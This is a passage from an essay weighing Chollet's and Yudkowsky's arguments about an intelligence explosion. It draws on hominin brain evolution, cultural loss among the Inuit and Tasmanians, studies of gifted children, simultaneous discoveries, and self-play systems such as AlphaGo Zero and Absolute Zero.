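| Wiring becomes twice as efficient | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Thinking becomes worth twice as much | Quadruples | Doubles |

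If returns diminished more sharply than a logarithm, better wiring would shrink the brain. So if better wiring caused the brain to grow, Yudkowsky is right that returns can't have been diminishing very sharply. But the brain also grows, in both columns, when thinking becomes more valuable, and the value of thinking depends partly on the animal's environment.

The phrase "rising returns" can mislead here too, because in both formulas each extra unit of brain adds less than the one before if nothing else changes. The growth of human brains shows that conditions came to favour larger brains, but not that a brain twice the size of ours would be more than twice as good.

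Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument can measure very little. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the wiring. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* (an early relative of ours with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's) had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. He also doubts that difficult births fully explain why brains stopped growing, since some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Perhaps by then more thinking no longer led to more children (the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann had only one), whatever else it might have produced.

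### Knowledge to fill a larger brain

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) attribute the growth in brain size to a rise in the value of thinking. They argue that a larger brain is useful because it can hold more knowledge about things like food, predators and tools, and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if there is knowledge to learn.

Their simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or roughly five to six million years. Each individual learns alone or from others, and can't know more than its brain can hold. Knowledge reduces the risk of dying, while brain size increases it. An individual with an empty brain of 50 units has a 25% chance of dying before it can reproduce, and one with an empty brain of 100 units is certain to die.

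An individual that learns only from its parent gains nothing at first from a brain larger than the parent's, because the parent has no knowledge to fill the extra space. But under some conditions, especially when copying is accurate and learners can choose to copy the most knowledgeable member of the group, a feedback loop begins in which accumulated knowledge makes larger brains worthwhile, and larger brains store and pass on more of it. If copying became less accurate, brains would shrink again. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found such a loop in their own simulation.

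These simulations show that the process is possible but don't show that it happened. Their designers built in the assumption that the benefits of brains come through knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues reproduce some real patterns, such as the tendency of primates with larger brains to live in larger groups and have longer childhoods, but other theories also predict these patterns.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, modelled how a female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain gives her skills, which she uses to get more energy alone, with a partner, against a rival, or with a partner against another pair. The researchers tried every mixture of these four kinds of challenge to find the one that produced a body and brain of human size. The best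 mixture was about 60% challenges faced alone against nature, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with a real average of about 1.31 for women.

González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture to fit the human figures, so the close match isn't an independent test. But the model does offer an explanation of which conditions make a larger brain more beneficial. Cooperation reduced the benefit, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of growing a brain that needs a lot of energy. Competition between individuals either made the brain too large for the body or led to a collapse in which growing a brain was no longer worthwhile. Human-sized brains evolved only if learning more remained almost as useful as before. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, since a young person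 who can draw on the skills of a whole population doesn't soon run out of useful things to learn. They didn't simulate culture, so this is an interpretation.

Social life favours large brains in the first account but mostly works against them in the second. In both, the benefit of a larger brain depended on what there was to learn and what problems the learner faced. That supports Chollet's view of human evolution, and it gives *k* at least as large a role as *e*.

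A newer version of the energy model challenges Yudkowsky's argument more directly. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), González-Forero reports that brains in the model tripled in size without any direct selection for larger brains. Selection acted on fertility late in development, and brain size rose with it because the same genes affected both. Similarly, farmers who breed horses only for height also get larger hooves. If human brains grew like this, we can't infer from their growth how useful each addition was. The link between brains and fertility arose only where finding food was difficult and learning continued to bring benefits, so the environment is still part of the explanation. Biologists haven't settled the matter. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose choosing between such models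 by how well they reproduce the growth of brains and bodies in six hominin species.

### What evolution was selecting for

Some people infer from the evolution of humans from apes that AI might also make a sudden leap. Evolution roughly tripled the size of an ape's brain and adjusted its wiring, and the resulting species builds rockets. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, invent technology or accumulate culture, so easy improvements in those abilities remained. Once our ancestors began to benefit from those abilities, he says, a few simple changes could have an enormous effect.

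Christiano says people are better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a less dramatic margin than at other things. Similarly, a carmaker that has never cared whether its cars float could make them float far better with a few cheap changes, but a boatbuilder who has worked on floating for 30 years can't expect the same. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the boatbuilder, because they have been trying to make their systems useful all along and will have found the easy improvements. He therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly continuously.

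Natural selection also didn't select for civilisation, because an inventor's children gain only a little from an idea that benefits everyone, and selection can't act on what the idea will be worth in 10,000 years. This weakens any attempt to infer the power of human intelligence from the number of offspring it brought, including the argument from the growth of brains.

Christiano's reply is about how sudden the gains will be and doesn't address how large they could eventually become. It is also less reassuring about abilities that developers aren't aiming for. A system trained to be a good assistant might abruptly improve at something nobody had measured, for the same reason that apes did.

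### A larger mind in today's culture

If Yudkowsky reads the evolutionary evidence correctly, returns to thinking hadn't diminished sharply by the time brains reached human size. A mind with several times the capacity of a human brain and access to everything people know should therefore do considerably better than we do. To conclude this, he has to assume that returns don't start to diminish sharply just above human size, and that what helped hominids survive is a fair guide to what helps a scientist.

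The cultural brain hypothesis is the theory most favourable to culture, yet it implies that a larger mind would gain a great deal today, at least until it had absorbed what people already know. A hominid whose parents knew all there was to know had little use for a brain larger than everyone else's, because there was nothing more to learn. Muthukrishna and colleagues say that when difficult births stopped brains from growing, knowledge continued to grow because people divided it among themselves and spent longer in education. A single person can now learn only a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky makes the same observation in his reply for MIRI, and adds that every newborn has to start again from nothing. A mind with room for all of medicine, chemistry and statistics could connect findings that no one person has ever known together.

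In the energy model, the gain from extra skill depends on the problem. Extra skill stops helping with foraging at some point, but it may keep helping with curing cancer for much longer. However, the model's result about cooperation also applies to a mind surrounded by specialists. A company that already employs good chemists, statisticians and doctors would gain less from a mind that combines their skills than a lone researcher would.

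Chollet's conclusion follows from the comparison with apes only if people already get nearly everything out of their culture that any mind could. The bonobo Kanzi lived around spoken English, tools and patient teachers for most of his life, but he could use only a small part of what they offered. Nothing in the evidence from apes suggests that people have no more to get from their culture.

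## What history and the lives of gifted people show

Gifted people in the Stone Age had much the same brains as gifted people today but achieved far less, so Chollet argues in his 2017 essay that culture sets the limit. He also thinks a better brain adds little, because even among people who grow up in the same culture, most of those with exceptional IQs lead fairly ordinary lives.

### A gifted person 10,000 years ago

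Chollet imagines someone of high potential born 10,000 years ago, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI. This person speaks one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learns to read or write, and is exposed to little knowledge and few mental challenges. Chollet thinks most people today are only a bit better off, and he sees no sign that our opportunities now exceed what our brains could make use of.

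His main point is surely right. Four hundred generations is a short time in evolution, and people's brains were about as large at the start of that period as they are now. Someone with Newton's brain could not have explained the planets' orbits without numerals, geometry or records of where the planets had been.

He is less convincing about the lack of mental challenges. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes what the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada had to know to survive a year. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They built snow houses with an entrance tunnel below floor level, which kept the inside at 10 to 20 °C. They had no springy wood for bows and probably no glue that held in the damp cold, so they lashed a web of sinew to the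 back of a short bow to keep it from breaking. A gifted child in such a society had plenty to learn but lacked the particular knowledge and tools that lead to physics or computing.

Yudkowsky asks whether Chollet expects technology to advance over the next 100 years. If he does, then people haven't yet taken every opportunity their environment offers. Chollet could answer that opportunities come in sequence, and that today's technology makes only the next step possible. Yudkowsky then asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't go through the steps much faster.

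Some of the steps between stone tools and computers depended on slow physical processes. Breeding better wheat, for example, takes many harvests, however clever the farmer is. Other steps, such as writing numbers with a sign for zero, needed no equipment beyond a stick and some sand, and people could in principle have taken them thousands of years earlier. History gives only a partial answer to Yudkowsky's question, because nobody has worked out how much of the 10,000 years was spent on each kind of step.

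### Explorers who starved where others lived

Boyd and colleagues describe a kind of accidental experiment in which European explorers were stranded where local people lived well. In one famous case, an expedition left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, made the last stage from a depot at Cooper Creek with William Wills, John King and Charles Gray, carrying food for twelve weeks. They got close to the north coast after about eight weeks, but the journey back took longer, and Gray died four days before the others reached the depot. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the men at the depot had waited four months and left about nine hours before the three returned.

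The three survivors soon had to live off the land. According to Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003), the men failed to trap birds or rats and never worked out how to catch the fish in the creek, though the local Yandruwandha people often gave them some. They came to depend on bread made from nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate. They seemed to be eating enough but grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died at the end of June 1861. King went to the Yandruwandha, who fed him and took him in, and he was still alive when a relief party arrived in September.

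Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and people who lack the vitamin develop beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. The Yandruwandha prepared the plant so that it was safe to eat. The museum says that the explorers ate it raw, while State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says that they tried to copy the local cakes but didn't know to soak the seed. *Wernicke’s encephalopathy*, a medical review, treats the claim that they didn't soak it as speculation. It adds that the enzyme can withstand high temperatures, so baking may not have destroyed it.

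Nobody in 1861 knew about vitamins, including the Yandruwandha. Henrich and McElreath point out that people often inherit such methods and use them with little idea of why they work. Many people had developed this one by trial and error over generations, and three intelligent men could not invent it in two months.

The case has weaknesses as an experiment. Henrich and McElreath say that the planning could not have been more extensive, but this overstates how well prepared the expedition was. Burke had never explored before and could neither survey nor navigate, and his equipment included an oak table and 50 gallons of rum for the camels. He distrusted the Yandruwandha and, according to the library, rudely refused gifts of food from people he thought inferior. The explorers could have learned how to treat nardoo by asking. Burke died partly because he wouldn't use the culture around him, while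 King, who presumably had no better a brain, survived by using it.

Boyd and colleagues give two Arctic cases that are easier to compare. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and every man died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. Amundsen's smaller group was an advantage, since he had a crew of six and more than a hundred of Franklin's men went ashore at once, but knowledge clearly mattered too.

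These cases show that human intelligence can't quickly replace a missing culture. They don't show how much a better brain would add, and neither does the story of Intel's chip designers on a desert island.

### Tools that disappeared

If most of people's abilities come from culture, a society that loses part of its culture should lose abilities too, even though its members' brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. For the next 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, so they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. Boyd and colleagues report that they remembered these tools but could not recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how, the Polar Inuit took up all three immediately, and their population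 began to grow again. This is good evidence for Chollet's side, because the survivors had the materials and a strong motive, and even knew that such tools could be made.

Tasmania is the more famous but more doubtful example. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians' technology then became simpler. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools vanished soon afterwards. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago.

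Henrich explains the losses with a model of how people copy skills. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but by luck or experiment a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. If *N* is the number of learners, α is how far the most common result falls short of the model's skill, and β is how widely the results vary, the average skill changes in each generation by

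β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

Suppose that α is nine times β. With 10,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.8β in a generation. With 4,000, it falls by about 0.1β, because the group now has too few lucky learners to make up for the usual errors. For a simpler skill, where α is only seven times β, 4,000 learners are more than enough. A population that shrinks or becomes isolated would therefore gradually lose its complex skills while keeping its simple ones.

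Several researchers reject this account. Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the tasks they had. He thinks people are more likely to drop a skill because they have changed how they get food than because they have too few experts to copy. Read also separates knowledge from motor skill, but Henrich (2006) replied that he had used "skill" to mean both. Read (2012) added that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor data on fishing tools in Oceania supports the model. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider use of such models in archaeology and concluded that population size doesn't explain the changes in technology that archaeologists have found. Henrich and others replied that the reviewers had ignored work linking population size to rates of innovation. The evidence that Tasmanians once fished is also uncertain,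 because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich accepts this possibility but says his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

The dispute is about why tools change, and no one in it suggests that Tasmanian brains got worse. But if Read is right, Tasmania is no longer an example of people losing abilities they needed, and the argument has to rely on cases like that of the Polar Inuit.

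If Henrich is right, his formula helps Yudkowsky's case. The size of α depends on both how hard the skill is and how well people learn. Reducing α by one β has the same effect on the skill as multiplying the population by about 2.7. Better learners can therefore substitute for a larger society in this model, so it doesn't support the claim that only culture counts.

### A century of rising test scores

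Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek covered 271 samples, with nearly four million people in 31 countries, from 1909 to 2013. Scores on full IQ tests rose by 2.8 points a decade. Scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns rose by 4.1, about twice as fast as scores on tests of learned knowledge.

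Genes can't have changed enough in a century to produce the rise in scores, so nearly all of it must come from the environment. Evidence from Norway supports this. Scores there rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then began to fall. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers, so a change in which families have children can't explain them.

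It is less clear that people became more intelligent. Taken literally, the figures mean that the average person of a century ago would score about 72 by today's standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, which nobody believes. Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories, which raises their scores on the tests. A modern child asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common says that both are mammals, while a sensible answer in 1900 was that you use dogs to hunt rabbits.

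The effect doesn't separate the environment from the brain either, because children in 1990 were better fed than children in 1910 and had fewer serious infections, and both affect how a brain grows. Scott Alexander mentions in Astral Codex Ten that adding iodine to people's diets raised average scores by a few points. Some of the gain therefore probably came from better brain development, much as some of the Romanian adoptees' loss seems to have come from having smaller brains. The rest of the gain supports Chollet, because it shows that people's surroundings in 1910 were limiting their performance on a certain kind of abstract problem, which rose as those surroundings improved.

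### Chollet's figures on IQ

Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes Chollet on high IQs. He accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 will probably do better in life than someone with an IQ of 70. But he says that this relationship no longer holds above a certain point, and that there is no evidence that a score of 170 leads to more impact than a score of 130. He writes that Richard Feynman and James Watson reported IQs of 126 and 124, the same scores as countless mediocre scientists. He adds that about 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

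Chollet cites a meta-analysis by Tarmo Strenze as evidence of a "visible, if somewhat weak" correlation between IQ and success. Strenze found correlations of about 0.56 with later education, a little over 0.4 with occupation and about 0.2 with income. Only the correlation with income is weak, and Strenze calls intelligence a powerful predictor of success, though not much better than school grades or the parents' social position.

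The figure of 50,000 is easy to check from the way intelligence tests are scored. Test makers set the average score at 100, choose a standard deviation (a score's typical distance from the average, in points), and fit the scores to a normal curve. The table applies three such scales to 7.6 billion people, roughly the world's population when Chollet wrote.

| Standard deviation of the scale | People who score 170 or more | Number in the world |
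|---|---|---|
| 15 points, now the most common | 1 in 650,000 | 12,000 |
| 16 points, on some older tests | 1 in 165,000 | 46,000 |
| 24 points, on the Cattell scale | 1 in 565 | 13 million |

So Chollet's number is about right on a 16-point scale but about four times too high on the usual one, because an IQ of 170 means a different level of ability on each scale.

All of these numbers are doubtful as descriptions of real people. A typical test maker tries out a test on about 2,000 people, and the chance that at least one of them belongs to the top 1 in 650,000 is about 1 in 300. Nobody has therefore checked what a score of 170 means against people who are really at that level, and the standard modern test for adults stops at 160. The curve is also based on a sample from one country and year, so extending it to the whole world is a guess. Nobody has a list of the 12,000 people, so nobody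 knows what they have achieved. Many are children, and others have never had the chance to study science.

Single scores aren't much better. Feynman's came from a school test. If its margin of error was nine points either way, which is common for a short test, his true score could have been as high as 135. We also don't know which abilities it measured. In 1939 he was one of the five top scorers in the Putnam competition, the main mathematics contest for American undergraduates, so the school test must have failed to measure some of his ability.

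Chollet's comparison also leaves out the number of people at each level. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, there are about 2,800 people between 120 and 140 for every one above 160. If someone above 160 were 100 times as likely as someone in the lower group to become a great scientist, the lower group would still produce about 28 great scientists for every one from the higher. We should therefore expect most great scientists to have scores like Watson's even if extra ability helps enormously.

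Finally, Chollet writes that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would achieve "proportionally exceptional" things. But IQ scores only rank people and place those ranks along a curve, so someone who scores 170 does not have 1.7 times the intelligence of someone who scores 100, and nobody knows how much more achievement would be proportional to the difference.

### Children who were far ahead at thirteen

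To find out whether the relationship breaks down, we need to measure many able people early and follow them for decades. The psychologist Julian Stanley began such a project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It has followed more than 5,000 people. The researchers gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a test for American 17-year-olds who hope to go to university. It was hard enough to separate the top 1 in 100 from the top 1 in 10,000, who both get nearly everything right on an ordinary school test.

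On the 15-point scale, the top 1 in 100 begins at an IQ of about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156. This study tested mathematical and verbal reasoning rather than IQ, so these IQ equivalents are only approximate. Still, Chollet says that more ability stops helping in this range.

Greater ability helps even among very able people. In 2005 Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow compared 1,975 participants, all from the top 1 in 100, when they were about 33. Those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income and a tenured post at a leading university. In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Comparing people with roughly the same amount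 of education matters because abler children may simply get more of it.

In one later report, 1,650 participants from the top 1 in 100 had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books and held 681 patents by about the age of 50. In another, 142 of 320 participants from the top 1 in 10,000 (44%) had a doctorate by the age of 38, compared with a few per cent of American adults. A separate programme at Duke University followed 259 children of the same ability level, and by the age of 40 about 37% of them had doctorates and 9% held patents.

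These results also give Chollet's view some support. Only 4.1% of the 1,650 had tenure at a major research university, and hardly any of them changed the world. Talent searches also don't hold the environment fixed. Parents had to enter their children, many of the children later took advanced summer courses, and universities competed for them in a way they didn't for their classmates. The help that a high score attracts may explain some of the difference between the top and the bottom of the group, but it would be hard to explain all of it that way, since everyone in the group had scored high enough to be noticed.

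Chollet claimed that extra ability makes no difference beyond a point not far above 130, but in this study it made a difference as far up as the researchers could measure. The study can't test the score of 170 that he chose, because too few people score that high, and a patent is a modest achievement compared with discovering the structure of DNA.

### Sidis and von Neumann

Boaz Barak mentions William James Sidis to suggest that intelligence alone doesn't change history. Sidis entered Harvard in 1909 at the age of 11 and lectured to its mathematical club on four-dimensional bodies a few months later. After he graduated, he taught briefly, went to court over his part in a socialist march, and then spent the rest of his life in clerical jobs, avoiding reporters. He wrote a long book about collecting streetcar transfers and died at 46. Writers often give him an IQ of 250 or more, but this figure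 rests on hearsay rather than a documented test.

Chollet says that if brains were decisive, people with rare IQs would solve problems others thought unsolvable. Yudkowsky replies with Scott Aaronson's answer, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" John von Neumann helped found game theory, put quantum mechanics on a firm mathematical basis, worked on the atomic bomb and described the design that most computers still use.

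Either man's life can be used to support either side. Von Neumann had private tutors in Budapest and the best mathematicians in Europe for colleagues, and he was in his prime when governments suddenly needed bombs and computers. Sidis had educated parents and went to Harvard, so he didn't lack the environment that usually produces scientists, but years of unwanted publicity had made him want to be left alone. We also know about both men because something unusual happened to them. Two biographies can't show what great ability does, because we would need to know how many equally able children end up like Sidis and how many like von Neumann.

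### Discoveries that several people make at once

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together, so an invention depends less on any particular person than on the state of the culture.

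Chollet made a similar remark in his interview for AI Podcast Clips, saying that without a great problem Einstein might have remained a patent clerk. He thinks that many people today are probably just as clever but have never met such a problem. Einstein's case doesn't fit this argument well, because he was still a patent clerk when he published the special theory of relativity in 1905, and hundreds of people with better jobs could read about the same problem in the physics journals.

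Einstein's example does support the view that a problem can be solved only after the necessary earlier work has been done. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, which nobody could have done in 1805.

In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, reported on 264 multiple discoveries he had examined. He noticed that the greatest scientists take part in many of them. Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 with about thirty other people. Merton concluded that a genius is not indispensable, because others would have made each discovery in time, but that one genius does the work of a large number of other scientists. If he is right, both sides are partly right, because the culture determines which discoveries are within reach, and ability affects how many of them a person makes and how soon.

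The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that Merton's list could arise even if discoveries weren't inevitable. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, some apples will end up with several hands on them. The table compares the expected numbers with Merton's cases.

| Independent discoverers, or hands on one apple | Merton's discoveries | Apples out of 1,000 |
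|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is close, apart from a few discoveries that very many people made. But the same calculation leaves 368 of the apples untouched. If science is at all like this, a large share of ripe problems go unsolved in any generation because nobody happens to try them, and more scientists or better ones would solve some of them. The figure of 368 comes from Price's assumption that there are as many people as apples, not from a measurement. With two people for each apple, about 135 would remain untouched.

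People certainly have missed some advances that were within reach. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and almost nobody took notice until three botanists arrived at much the same results in 1900. Biology was ready for the idea for much of that time, but almost no one saw that it mattered, which was partly a failure of intelligence and partly one of attention and institutions.

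### Minds outside the human range

Everyone in these comparisons had a human brain. The cases of lost and missing culture show how people fare without some of the knowledge they would usually inherit. A new machine would not be in Burke's position, because its makers can give it the written part of that knowledge at the start. It might still lack the unwritten part, such as how a skilled technician handles a delicate sample, and the case of the Polar Inuit shows how much can depend on such knowledge.

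The studies of gifted people at least compare people of different ability, but the range is very small if Yudkowsky is right that human brains share one design. We can learn almost nothing from von Neumann's limits about those of a far larger and faster mind, because he would have been about as impressive whether such a mind could do extraordinary things or very little more than he could.

The same reasoning is a caution against using the precocious children to predict superintelligence. Achievement rises with ability between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 10,000, but beyond that short range it could keep rising or soon level off. If achievement had already levelled off within the range, Chollet would have had real evidence that the environment had become the limit, and he would only have had to argue that the same holds for machines.

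We can't place a machine on the scale of human intelligence by giving it an IQ test. Barak noted in 2017 that a program already did better than most people on such tests, and he expected one to score 300, or the maximum, before long. Among people, a high score goes with many other abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that an AI system's excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming it has broad ability, and that failing at something obvious doesn't prove it lacks broad ability.

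## Whether a machine can supply its own problems, data and culture

Einstein could solve his problem only because earlier physicists had brought it within reach. A machine that could produce its own problems would not have to wait for other people to prepare them. In his 2017 essay, Chollet objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that intelligence can grow only through a "co-evolution" of the mind, its body and its environment, a line that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI. But a machine that made harder problems and better data for itself as it improved would be changing its mind and its environment together, so it would meet Chollet's condition.

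### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in October 2017, a few weeks before Chollet's essay came out. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, began by imitating human games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and instead generated its own practice by playing against itself, a method called self-play.

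Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that works roughly as follows.

1. A neural network takes a position as its input. It gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its settings are random at first, so both are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. This takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds a better move than the network's own first choice.
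3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates come closer to who actually won.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which makes the search stronger too.

The cycle works because the network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a stronger player to imitate. The gap was still large at the end of training. The final network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

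AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

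AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. The human-trained network played better at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Quanta Magazine (2017) wrote that the advance "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become".

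Yudkowsky points out that no human working alone could have reinvented Go and then beaten its greatest masters. If a program could surpass everything people know about Go, he sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass what they know about reasoning or scientific research. He adds that people had no aliens to learn from, so humanity must have taught itself by some kind of self-play.

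AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of experience. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing five games a day almost 2,700 years. Its example shows that needing so much experience hardly slows a learner down if it can get that experience quickly enough.

### What the rules of Go provide

Experience was easy to generate because the rules of Go are a complete simulator. They determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. A computer can apply them millions of times with very little computation, and they determine the winner without a human judge.

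Hardly any work outside games has rules that let a computer calculate the result of an action. No such rules exist for what a new drug will do to a patient, so somebody has to give the drug to people and wait. Even then, doctors may disagree about whether it worked.

Yudkowsky is right that people had no aliens to teach them, but they learned from the physical world as well as from one another. Farmers who tried a new way of planting could see from the harvest whether it was better, and badly designed bridges fell down. These checks were slow, but without them, a civilisation that practised only on its own opinions could have become very confident and still been wrong.

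AlphaGo Zero also depended on human culture for its design, though not for the games it learned from. Silver and colleagues report that a newer type of network raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and that merging two networks into one raised it by about 600 more. Human researchers had developed both improvements.

### The problem problem

A simulator is not enough if the game in it is too easy. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a solitaire game on a Go board in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, where 72 of them enclose the other 289 points. A player who has found this solution has nothing left to learn from the game, however large its brain.

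A learner stops improving when its tasks run out, so somebody has to keep supplying harder ones. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind call this the "problem problem". Their view is close to Chollet's because it treats the environment as the limit on an otherwise capable mind.

Adding an opponent with white stones turns the same board into Go, which has kept people busy for thousands of years. Each time one player improves, the other faces a harder problem. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, and they suggest that competition and cooperation have driven innovation in nature in the same way.

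They say the challenges grow more complex only under certain conditions. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who learns to beat rock switches to paper, the opponent adapts by switching to scissors, and the first player then switches to rock. Both keep adapting, but neither improves. Go largely avoids this cycle, but a machine that plays 29 million games of Go still learns only Go. To become more capable in general, a machine needs problems that become more varied as well as harder.

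### Models that write their own exercises

Computer programs are a much broader source of problems than a board game. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that writes coding exercises and then tries to solve them. In one kind of exercise, the model gets a program and an input and has to work out the output. For example, a program that reverses a list and drops the first item turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 1. In another, it gets a program and an output and has to find an input that produces that output. In a third, it gets some inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

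The model earns one reward for solving exercises and another for setting good ones. Setting an exercise earns nothing if the model always solves it or never does. Otherwise, the reward rises with the failure rate, so an exercise that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns three quarters of a point. Once an exercise has become easy, the model earns little or nothing for writing others like it. This is a direct attempt to address the problem problem.

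The method worked, at least for a while. Models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gained about 6, 10 and 13 percentage points respectively, on average, across tests of coding and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 15 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on code. Three models are weak evidence, but the results suggest that larger models gain more from making their own exercises.

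The outside checker in *Absolute Zero* is a Python interpreter. It runs each program and gives the true output, so the model can't earn a reward for an answer that merely looks right. The "zero" in the title means only that people supplied no exercises. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code before they began setting their own exercises.

R-Zero, a system from August 2025, works without an interpreter. It too has a model that sets problems, mostly in mathematics, but it treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct, so the solver can be trained to repeat its own mistakes. A model with four billion parameters still gained about 6.5 points on mathematical tests. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

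### Environments for other kinds of work

AI companies now buy or build simulated environments for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and receives rewards. An environment might imitate an office's software or a company's computer network. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. They would be unlikely to spend that much if their models could already make everything they needed.

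Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the shortage will be temporary. Once AI systems can do AI research, he expects them to create their own data and environments, and to find a way to learn from far fewer examples. He thinks people prove that such a method exists, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A system that had learned many kinds of digital work this way might need only a small sample of human work to confirm that its method also works in the physical world.

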